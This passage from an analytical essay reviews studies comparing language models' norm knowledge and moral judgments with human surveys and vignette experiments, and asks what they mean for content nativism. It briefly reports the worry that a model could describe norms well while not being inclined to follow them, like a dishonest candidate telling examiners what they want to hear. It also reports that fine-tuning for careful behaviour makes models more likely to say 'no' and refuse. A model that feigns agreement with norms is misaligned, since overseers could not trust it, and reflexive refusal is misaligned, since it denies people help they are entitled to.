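Traits that models and people share are harder to interpret when the subject is norms. People tend to treat what is common as right, and a model that did the same might have picked up the tendency through general learning, as Heyes would expect, or copied it from human writing. A difference between models and people would be easier to interpret. Sripada and Stich suggested that norm acquisition may wind down some time after adolescence. If adults who move to a new society do learn its norms less readily than children, and a model trained on one culture and then on another shows no such decline, the cause of the human decline is probably biological. It might still be a general effect of aging rather than something specific to norms,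 since adults also learn languages less readily.

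## Tests of models' norm knowledge against human survey judgments

Early tests of what language models know about norms scored their answers against a key. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, collected 12,383 multiple-choice questions in social studies and language arts, covering 402 skills, from IXL, an American practice website for schoolchildren. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 89.4 per cent across the two subjects, compared with 38.4 per cent for random guessing. Yuan and colleagues described recent models as only slightly below human performance, but their human figure was a reference score of 90, which IXL treats as mastery of a skill, not children's average score on the same questions.

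The questions also test knowledge of social norms only loosely. About four-fifths come from language arts, where one example asks which of four sentences states a fact. A social studies example asks which of four statements is a law. A pupil could answer both correctly without knowing how to behave in a social setting such as a funeral.

Because a norm is a group's shared standard, the closest thing to a correct answer about it is what the group's members say. Later tests therefore compare models' answers with people's survey responses.

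### Everyday behaviour in 555 scenarios

The most detailed test of this kind is by Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, extending a method that Price and Bouffard introduced in 1974. The behaviours include arguing, belching, crying, praying audibly and taking a selfie. The situations include a bus, a church, a job interview, a family dinner and one's own room. Many of the scenarios, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, are ones for which hardly anybody has ever stated a rule, so a model cannot do well on them by repeating advice from an etiquette book.

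The human ratings came from 555 people in the United States, coincidentally the same as the number of scenarios. Strimling's group recruited them online in January 2023, aiming for a balance of gender, age, education and political views. Each person rated 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

The models had a slightly different task. The researchers asked them to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario on this scale, and to estimate the average rating, using up to two decimals and adding no comment. They also explained in the prompt how to read the short phrases. For example, "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus, not writing on its surface. The researchers gave each model each scenario five times and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August.

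GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the average human ratings (R² = 0.89). R² was 0.91 for GPT-5, 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, and between the two for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also calculated each model's mean absolute error, the average distance in scale points between its estimates and the average human ratings. They calculated the same error for each participant's own ratings and counted how many participants had a larger error than each model.

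| Model | Error, continuous scale | Error, whole numbers | People outperformed, continuous scale | People outperformed, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4.5's result on the continuous scale but the other three models' results on the whole-number scale, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look bigger than it was. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the whole-number columns are the fairer comparison, though the difference is small.

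GPT-5 had the highest R² but a larger mean absolute error than GPT-4.5. It was better at placing the scenarios relative to one another, but its ratings were further from the ones people gave. This can happen because R² ignores a constant offset. If a model rated every scenario exactly one point too low, its R² would be 1 and its mean absolute error would also be 1.

### Reading in church

Some of the errors were large. Americans gave reading in church an average of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.35 and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated 4.92. Strimling and colleagues suspect that these models interpreted this as reading privately during the service, whereas the respondents thought of hymns and scripture. All four models put mumbling at the movies between 1.04 and 1.92, against a human average of 4.00. The word "mumble" has negative connotations, but mumbling may be the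 most considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four overestimated the rating for kissing at the movies, perhaps because films and novels focus on the couple and leave out the people sitting behind them.

The models tended to err in the same direction. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Sampling error in the human ratings explains a little of this. If the few dozen people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually lenient, every model would appear too strict about it. But the human averages had a median standard error of 0.32, which is a variance of about 0.1, and the variance of the models' errors must have been close to 1. By this rough calculation, sampling error accounts for a correlation of about 0.1, so most of the agreement reflects errors the models share.

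Strimling and colleagues suggest that the shared errors may reflect the limits of learning from text, and that full social understanding might also require bodily experience. Their own results make me doubt this interpretation for several of the scenarios.

GPT-5 rated reading in church 1.62 points too high. Its rating of reading in class was off by only 0.19 points, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 5.74 points too low. GPT-5 could hardly have come so close on reading in class if text lacked the information needed to judge it.

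A simpler explanation is that the phrases are vague. "Read in class" might mean following the textbook or hiding a novel under the desk. In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) collected about 155,000 norms with the circumstances in which they hold, and found that small changes in circumstance often reverse a norm. For example, a customer in a café may drink coffee, but the barista on duty may not. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from assuming different details than the survey respondents did, rather than from ignorance of the norm.

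### Own ratings and estimated averages

A more serious problem with the claim that models outperform nearly everyone is that the models estimated the average rating while the people gave their own ratings. The researchers scored both by their distance from the average.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that all 555 people know exactly how the average American would rate every scenario, but that their own opinions deviate from that average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the deviations follow a bell curve, their average size is the standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.8, so a typical person's mean absolute error is

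1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 1.2

A model whose estimates err with a standard deviation of 0.85 has a mean absolute error of

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68

The model's error score is lower than the typical person's, and would be lower than practically everyone's, even though every person in the comparison knows the norms perfectly and the model's norm knowledge is imperfect. If each person's deviations are independent across scenarios, error scores based on 50 ratings would have a standard deviation of only about 0.13, so a person would have to score four standard deviations below the typical score to match the model.

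The real spread of opinion was probably wider than in the example. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario. With that many ratings, a standard error of 0.32 implies a standard deviation of about 2 points.

They defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness mainly reports what a person takes the shared norm to be, and only secondarily expresses a preference. This is partly right, since someone who likes to sing on the bus can still know that it is out of place and rate it accordingly. But when ratings of the same act differ by several points, either some people have misjudged the shared standard or they have applied their own, and we cannot tell which from the ratings. This problem does not affect the R² values, because they compare the models with the group rather than with individuals.

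Strimling and colleagues proposed giving people and models the same task, and the same four researchers have since done so in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026). They compared six models with 320 people who also estimated the population's averages for these scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the mismatch between tasks does not fully explain their advantage. This claim is more modest than saying that models beat at least 96 per cent of people, but it has better support.

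The people often gave extreme answers, treating an act as simply right or simply wrong, even though the question was about an average. They may have known the norms but had trouble with the numbers. A person can know not to shout in church without knowing whether Americans would rate it 0.8 or 1.9 on average. Or people may remember norms as rules about what is allowed, which would fit Sripada and Stich's norm database better than a graded record of approval would. We can't decide between these explanations from the estimates alone.

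People's errors were idiosyncratic, so averaging many people's estimates improved them dramatically. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because the models shared their errors. Invented numbers again show why. If 100 people err independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average errs with a standard deviation of 2/√100, or 0.2. If six models each err with a standard deviation of 0.85, and their errors correlate at 0.5, their average errs with a standard deviation of

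0.85 × √((1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6) ≈ 0.65

and adding more models of the same kind could never bring it below 0.60. A crowd of poor estimators can thus beat a committee of good ones.

Combined estimates from people and models were substantially more accurate than estimates from either alone, so people's estimates must contain information about American norms that the models' estimates lack. That information could come from living among Americans, or just from reading a vague phrase the way other people do.

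### How others react to a violation

People who know a norm usually also know what will happen if they break it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know this too. Its dataset, NormReact, contains 450 short descriptions of norm violations, based on everyday situations from Reddit. In one of them, a man wears underwear belonging to his friend and his brother. The researchers asked 871 American raters how the offender and any observers would feel, what the observers would do and what they should do. The observers were family and close friends, acquaintances and coworkers, or strangers. Answers about the observers' actions ranged from doing nothing, through gossip and confrontation, to telling the authorities.

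The raters expected people to hold back more as social distance grew. Doing nothing made up 22 per cent of the expected responses for family and close friends, 38 per cent for acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35 per cent to 12.5 and then to 8 across the same three groups.

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more sanctions than the raters did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. Four of the six shifted towards inaction for strangers, but strangers were still the hardest case. When the models predicted only whether an observer would impose any sanction, their average F1 score for strangers was 0.48 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect). When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models moved from gossip to open confrontation,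 while the raters continued to favour restraint.

The models also predicted less shame and guilt among the offender's close friends and relatives than human raters did. These emotions made up about 19 per cent of those that raters expected, but only 4 to 11 per cent of those that the models predicted. A mother whose son insults a guest may well be more ashamed than angry, but the models tended to portray observers as judging the offence with no personal stake in it.

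Rai and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the models' error. Moral outrage may be more common in training text than everyday restraint, and post-training may reward decisive verdicts or open condemnation. They tested only post-trained models, so they could not separate these causes. The first seems plausible because people are more likely to write about a row at a wedding than about the guests who noticed a rude remark and let it pass. A child at the wedding sees the guests who say nothing as well as the ones who object. If this explains the models' error, the error is not evidence that children need inherited mechanisms to learn when to hold back, because children can observe the restraint that the text leaves out.

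The human answers in NormReact are predictions too, and Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how harshly others will react. The models' predictions may therefore be even further from observers' actual behavior than from the raters' predictions.

### Norms in other societies

Americans produce a large share of the text that models learn from, so testing models on American norms favours them. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 nations. The survey measured moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such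 as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The main tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 150 scenarios, which combined 15 everyday behaviours with 10 situations. The human ratings came from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). The models again estimated the average rating, this time for a named society and on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

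All four models underestimated how much societies differ. The spread of their estimates across societies was, on average, 43 to 49 per cent of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. Within a scenario, the mean correlation between a model's estimates and the survey averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.33 across the models. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a model with a correlation of 0.3 will pick the stricter of two randomly chosen societies about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

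Prompts in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, but the models still made societies look too similar. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a clean comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70 per cent of a society's respondents were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings, the average correlation was 0.30, only slightly higher than the 0.28 in the original comparison.

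These results change how we should read the American ones. Much of the variation in ratings across the 555 American scenarios probably comes from differences between acts like fighting in church and drinking water in a park, which people in most societies would rank the same way. A model could therefore reach a high R² by capturing what people nearly everywhere find inappropriate, even if it reflected little that is distinctive about Americans. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three of four cases and second closest in the fourth. Yet those answers were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings.

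The models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary acts such as talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often respondents named vulgarity as the main moral concern. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviours seen as vulgar.

A child who grows up in Algiers learns Algerian norms, including the ones that nobody writes about. The models' failure to learn these norms from text does not show that the child has a special ability to learn them, because the models lack the child's experience of living there. A fairer comparison would be an American who had read widely about Algeria but never visited. The failure does show that a model's success in one well-documented country is a poor guide to how much text can teach about norms in general.

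### Predicting a verdict and giving one

A model that answers 2.73 for reading in church is making a claim about Americans, which it could do without accepting their norms. This is not quite commentary in Heyes's sense. The survey tests show that models have much of the knowledge that competent commentary requires, at least for familiar American situations. NormReact's question about what observers should do is closer to commentary. For friends, relatives and acquaintances, the models matched people less well on that question than on what observers would do.

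Models may also score well partly because they have learned which acts are common. People tend to rate frequent acts as more acceptable, so a model that had learned only how often people do each thing in each place might still predict the ratings fairly well. Researchers could check this by collecting frequency ratings for the same scenarios and testing whether a model's estimates still predict appropriateness among equally common acts.

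A model may not follow the norms it can describe. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) praised Strimling and colleagues' study but criticised a blog post by three of its authors for conflating a model's knowledge of norms with its inclination to follow them. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compares such models to candidates in imperial China, where officials were selected partly by their essays on Confucian ethics. A good essay showed that a candidate could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, which a dishonest candidate could also do. The comparison fits these surveys especially well because their prompts explicitly ask the model to predict what other people will say.

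The surveys also don't test whether a model can acquire a new norm. They combine familiar acts with familiar places, and a model's training data may include thousands of descriptions of people behaving well and badly in each. The model never has to infer a new norm from other people's behavior, as Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism does.

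## Vignette experiments on the structure of moral judgment

Content nativists base their argument for inherited moral principles on how people's verdicts change when a single feature of a case changes, rather than on survey ratings, which show what people think of one act in one place. Psychologists study these changes with vignettes, which are short stories written in matched versions.

The most famous pair of vignettes concerns a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Both choices trade one life for five, but people are much less willing to push than to divert. A common explanation is that the man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the siding is a side effect. People also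 tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Young children already distinguish moral offences from conventional ones. They typically say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would still be wrong.

People who draw these distinctions often cannot explain them. Someone asked why pushing is worse may give a reason that would also rule out using the switch. Content nativists such as Mikhail and Hauser see this as a sign that the underlying principles are inherited, since parents can hardly teach a principle they cannot state and children have little experience of such dilemmas. But the child in the litter example also learned something that nobody had explained to her, so it matters whether language models draw these distinctions too, including in cases that were not in their training data.

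### Means and side effects

Even early models reproduced the trolley pattern. *A moral Turing test* compared 30 people with two versions of GPT-3.5 on scenarios from the psychologist Joshua Greene's experiments, and reported that the models' answers shifted with the framing much as people's do. But philosophers have been writing about the trolley problem since 1967, so the models could have learned the standard verdicts from published discussions of it.

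Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) created new moral dilemmas in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They drew a causal diagram with three variables: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to act. They then used GPT-4 to fill in the people and events, producing 50 scenarios with eight versions each. For ten of these scenarios, 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated how permissible the conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm.

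People judged harm as a means slightly less permissible than harm as a side effect (a difference of 0.09 on the rating scale) and avoidable harm less permissible than harm that would have happened anyway (0.24). Both models showed the same two patterns. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference to the models' judgments. For people, the estimated difference was small and opposite to the expected direction, with harmful acts rated slightly more permissible than harmful omissions.

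One of the scenarios shows why this may not be judgment based on structure in new cases, even though it looks like it. Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park. The version in which the harm is a means begins, "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities, the renovation requires", and then says that residents will lose a beloved space for a while. A reader who relies on surface wording, and has learned that harsh verdicts go with phrases like "as a means to" when a harm is nearby, would judge this version more harshly too.

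A reader with a structural strategy asks whether the good result depends on the harm. The facilities would still improve if no resident minded losing the park, so the residents' disappointment is a side effect, whatever the sentence calls it, and this reader has no reason to rate this version lower. If other scenarios share the flaw, the people and the models may both have been reacting to how the harm was labeled.

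A better pair would leave out the label. Suppose a river is about to flood a village, and Ivo can open a gate into a side channel. In version A, the channel runs past Petra's barn to the sea. In version B, the channel ends at the barn, whose walls hold back water that would otherwise return to the village. In both versions, the water ruins the barn and the village is safe. Without the barn, the village would still be safe in A but would flood in B. A structural strategy therefore predicts a harsher verdict on B, while a surface-word strategy predicts similar verdicts on both. If the experimenter then adds to version A that Ivo opened the gate "as a means to" save the village, the surface-word strategy predicts a harsher verdict on A, while the structural strategy still predicts a harsher one on B.

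GPT-4 might have struggled with such a pair. When Fränken and colleagues asked it to write the scenarios, it could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so they generated the two kinds separately and checked them by hand. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about what current models would do.

### Published vignettes and reworded ones

Most early comparisons of models with people used vignettes from published experiments. *MoCa* (2023) tested models on causal and moral judgment tasks, and *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) dealt with permissible rule-breaking. In 2024, Guilherme Almeida and colleagues re-ran a series of experiments on moral and legal reasoning with language models in place of people. In the experiments on rule-breaking, the models' answers correlated very highly with people's. The models' answers also varied less between runs than people's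 answers vary between individuals, which exaggerated the effect sizes.

The vignettes, and often the results, were on the open web when developers collected the training text. A high correlation may therefore reflect memorization, and two groups of researchers have tried to find out how much of the correlation memorization explains.

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a word or two, or sometimes one letter, in 30 of those scenarios to give them a very different meaning. For example, a man who cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him". They had 374 Americans each rate either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated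 both sets: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

The models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded scenarios. Rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. People rated taking a shortcut to win a marathon at −2.51 and running on the course to win at 1.22. GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.8 and −3.9.

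Chance does not explain the drop, since the average rating for a reworded scenario has a standard error of only 0.16, given roughly 187 people per version and a typical standard deviation of about 2.2. The strangeness of the sentences might explain some of it. One asks about closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito", and a model trained on millions of misprints could treat "mosquito" as a mistake. But the instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not errors. The numbers may not hold for newer systems, because all four models are old by now, and Llama and Centaur already reacted more to the changes than the two GPT models did. They do show that a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 on published vignettes while hardly using the details of the text.

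In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) wrote new vignettes after the models' training data ended, matched them to published ones, and checked whether the models still agreed with people. The vignettes concerned the difference between a rule's wording and its purpose. For example, if a restaurant bans dogs to stop pets from disturbing the customers, a blind man who brings his well-trained guide dog violates only the wording, while someone who brings a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

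Wording and purpose both affected the judgments of people and of every model, in the old vignettes and the new. To the researchers' surprise, people gave slightly less weight to wording in the new vignettes, and all four models shifted in the same direction. Breaking the wording raised people's agreement by 2.78 points in the new vignettes, compared with 3.08 in the old ones. Nobody had published that difference, so the models could not have memorised it. In a later experiment with four newer, smaller models, Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The correlations between the models' answers and people's average answers had a median of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.77.

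The new vignettes, however, stay close to the old ones. "No Dogs Permitted" becomes "Dogs are forbidden", the guide dog becomes a service dog, and the monkey becomes a parrot. Schröder's group argues that models generalise to text that resembles their training text, so on their view models should do well here too. The two experiments are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Models can extend a judgment from a familiar case to a new one that resembles it in both wording and meaning. When the wording stayed similar but the meaning changed, the weaker models of 2024 followed the wording.

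Models may still be copying some published patterns even in follow-ups to the second experiment. People who must answer within four seconds rely more on a rule's purpose than people who have to wait fifteen seconds. Telling a model to hurry doesn't reduce its computation, so the instruction shouldn't change the answers of a model that simply applies the rule. It didn't change the answers of GPT-4o or a large Llama model. But Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted the way people do, either because they had learned the published finding or because they were imitating a person in a hurry.

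The rules in these stories are conventions that a restaurant owner could cancel. But none of the vignettes includes a question about whether the conduct would still be wrong if he did, so they don't test the distinction between moral and conventional offences.

### Acts, omissions and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against moral rules. People tend to favour inaction over action in these, and the models did so more strongly.

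The models also had a bias towards answering "no" that people lack. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. The models tended to answer no both to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", although a consistent answer would be yes to one and no to the other.

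A model's bias toward answering "no" can be mistaken for a moral principle about omissions. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two frames. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down painlessly. In the first frame, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model is asked whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it unless somebody objects, and the model is asked whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" means choosing inaction in both frames, but the deer keeps suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

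The models chose inaction in both frames at rates ranging from 6 per cent of dilemmas for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Within each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. Llama's rate fell from 49 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 11 per cent at 70 billion. But inaction is the "no" answer in both frames, so a program that always printed "no" would score 100 per cent. The results therefore cannot show whether a model prefers inaction or just the word "no". Lee's group did not test people. They also kept only dilemmas on which a model had given conflicting answers when it argued from different moral philosophies, which raised the rates considerably.

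The formatting of a prompt can affect models' answers as much as its phrasing. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold.

Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the version trained as a chatbot showed the biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur did not. The most likely explanation is that training an assistant to be careful also teaches it to hold back and refuse.

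If so, the chatbot resembles people for a reason that has little to do with how people come to treat omissions more leniently. The pretrained model's result is more interesting for the nativist. Its training data included a huge amount of human writing, with plenty of excuses of the form "I didn't do anything", yet its answers did not show the human preference for inaction. A nativist could argue that the preference is not there to be learned from text. But one model family is weak evidence for that, particularly since a base model is awkward to question and may treat a dilemma as the opening of a story. The human effect is also inconsistent, since people who read Noor and her colleagues' park scenarios did not treat omissions more leniently.

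### Picking out what matters

Part of moral judgment is noticing which details of a situation matter. A vignette's writer has already done some of this for the reader by including, for example, the side track in a trolley problem and leaving out the weather. In a real situation, someone who knows the norms has to pick out the relevant details herself.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Daniel Kilov and colleagues, examines whether vignettes, for this reason, make models look better than they are. One experiment used ready-made ethical scenarios. The other used new scenarios that mixed morally relevant features with irrelevant details, and compared the models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. According to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the models did as well as people or better under favourable conditions, but irrelevant details could change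 their judgments.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested models' moral judgments by adding 60 pieces of emotionally charged text or imagery that had no bearing on the choice. The judgments shifted by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with an obvious answer, and unpleasant additions had the largest effect. The idea for the distractors came from moral psychology, where researchers have long argued that trivial circumstances sway people too. Without a comparison to people given the same distractors, it is hard to say whether this is a defect of models or something they share with us.

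It is also not always clear which details are irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes small additions to dilemmas, such as a description of the victim's screams or a relationship between the people involved, and measures whether models become more likely to break a rule. Many people would say it matters whether a drowning man is your brother, so a model that ignored the relationship would be consistent but would have missed a norm.

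Zhu and Lazar think the sceptics have set models the wrong task. In an earlier benchmark, philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should mention, and models lost marks when their essays left items out. Zhu and Lazar had models write checklists too. On 100 dilemmas, the checklists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays covered 68 to 72 per cent.

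So the models have this knowledge. But even the tiny 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 covered 81 per cent, close to the best result, so a model can probably do well on this task by naming the considerations that come up in most dilemmas (who gets hurt, who consented, what someone promised). Kilov's scenarios are harder because the model must recognise which details matter in the particular case, such as a promise, and which don't.

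### What a match or a mismatch would mean

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call the central difficulty the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They recommend both tests that look for positive evidence of an ability and adversarial tests that try to make the apparent ability break down. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that acceptable verdicts do not by themselves establish moral competence.

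Someone deciding whether to trust a model to allocate organ transplants is right to have that worry. The dispute over content nativism requires less of a model, because it is about whether experience contains enough information to learn moral norms. A facsimile that only repeats published verdicts has not found that information, but one that matched human verdicts on thousands of new cases, where the wording suggested one verdict and the structure another, would have found it somewhere, whether or not it understood anything.

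Matches on the trolley problem or on Dillion's 464 scenarios are therefore very weak evidence. The matches that Nunes and colleagues found are stronger evidence, but they concern the wording and purpose of everyday rules, and Mikhail and Hauser never claimed that people inherit rules such as a ban on dogs in restaurants. Content nativists care most about the distinction between means and side effects. The evidence on new cases of that distinction is a small effect in two old models, on vignettes that partly reveal the answer.

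If a current model passed the barn test, a nativist could still reply that it had read the principle in some work of philosophy or law. That reply is weaker if the model also draws distinctions that nobody has written down, such as the unexplained shift in the weight of a rule's wording. People's inability to justify their verdicts would also be weaker evidence for nativism, because learning can apparently produce fluent judgment without a stated principle. Several of the models that Nunes's group tested had to answer with a single number and no written reasoning, and giving later models more room to reason mostly left their verdicts unchanged.

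A mismatch between model and human judgments is harder to use as evidence. GPT-4o-mini's trouble with the reworded scenarios is no evidence that people need an inherited moral principle, because the model failed at reading comprehension when it missed that running a marathon is not cheating. A mismatch would help content nativists if a pretrained model answered correctly, in case after case, that the village depends on the barn in version B and not in version A, but still judged the two versions alike. The model would then have learned the causal structure from text without learning that people care about it.

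## Training experiments that vary the amount and content of text

The models in the survey and vignette tests learned from far more text than any child could hear or read. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a person encounters roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the models in the vignette experiments, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the child's total.

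The gap is wider at the ages that matter most to the dispute. A child who takes in 100 million words at a steady rate over twelve years has taken in about 25 million by age three and 42 million by age five. Between those ages, children can already tell normative rules from other social rules. A model that needed 11 trillion words to do the same would not be evidence that 42 million are enough.

A model trained on 11 trillion words may not need most of them to learn norms. Researchers can find out how many it needs by training the same kind of network on different amounts of text. They have done this for grammar and, to some extent, for common sense.

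### How much text different abilities need

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind with RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. It compares the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, with versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of online books.

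The models learned grammar from the least text. The BLiMP test uses pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and training on billions more words added only 6 points. The models learned subject-verb agreement almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words.

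The models needed much more text to acquire common sense. Zhang's group measured it with puzzles about pronouns. The classic example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. A reader has to know something about councilmen, demonstrators and permits to see that it means the councilmen, and that it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". Scores on these puzzles rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training text, which is 10 to 300 times what a child has encountered by early adolescence. On broader reading tasks, the models also usually improved fastest beyond 1 billion words, and on most they were still improving at 30 billion.

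None of these tasks tests knowledge of norms. But knowing why a council might refuse a permit is closer to knowing norms than subject-verb agreement is, so we might guess that models also need billions of words to learn norms. I put only modest weight on that guess, because the pronoun puzzles gave noisy results and the original RoBERTa, unlike the smaller versions, had also trained on news and web pages. The late improvement may therefore be partly due to the kind of text as well as the amount.

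### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits both the size of a model's training corpus and the total number of words the model reads, counting repeats. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the smaller of the two main English tracks allows a corpus of 10 million words and a total exposure of 100 million. The larger track allows ten times as much of each. At the steady rate assumed above, 10 million words is about fourteen months of a child's experience.

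The first competition showed that a model can learn robust grammatical generalisations from 100 million words or fewer. The teams achieved this mainly through new training techniques and repeated passes over the text. Approaches modelled on child development, such as starting with easy material, helped less.

The closest thing to a social test in the competition is *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,374 items about basic world knowledge. The items cover 11 domains, one of which is social interactions such as helping and hindering. In each item, a model must match a sentence with the context that makes it plausible. To invent an example, "Ben is helping Ana" fits a context in which Ana is struggling to shut a suitcase and Ben sits on the lid, but not one in which he keeps opening it. Ivanova's group tested 20 models with 1.3 billion to 70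 billion parameters. All of them did worse than people overall, though the results varied drastically between domains.

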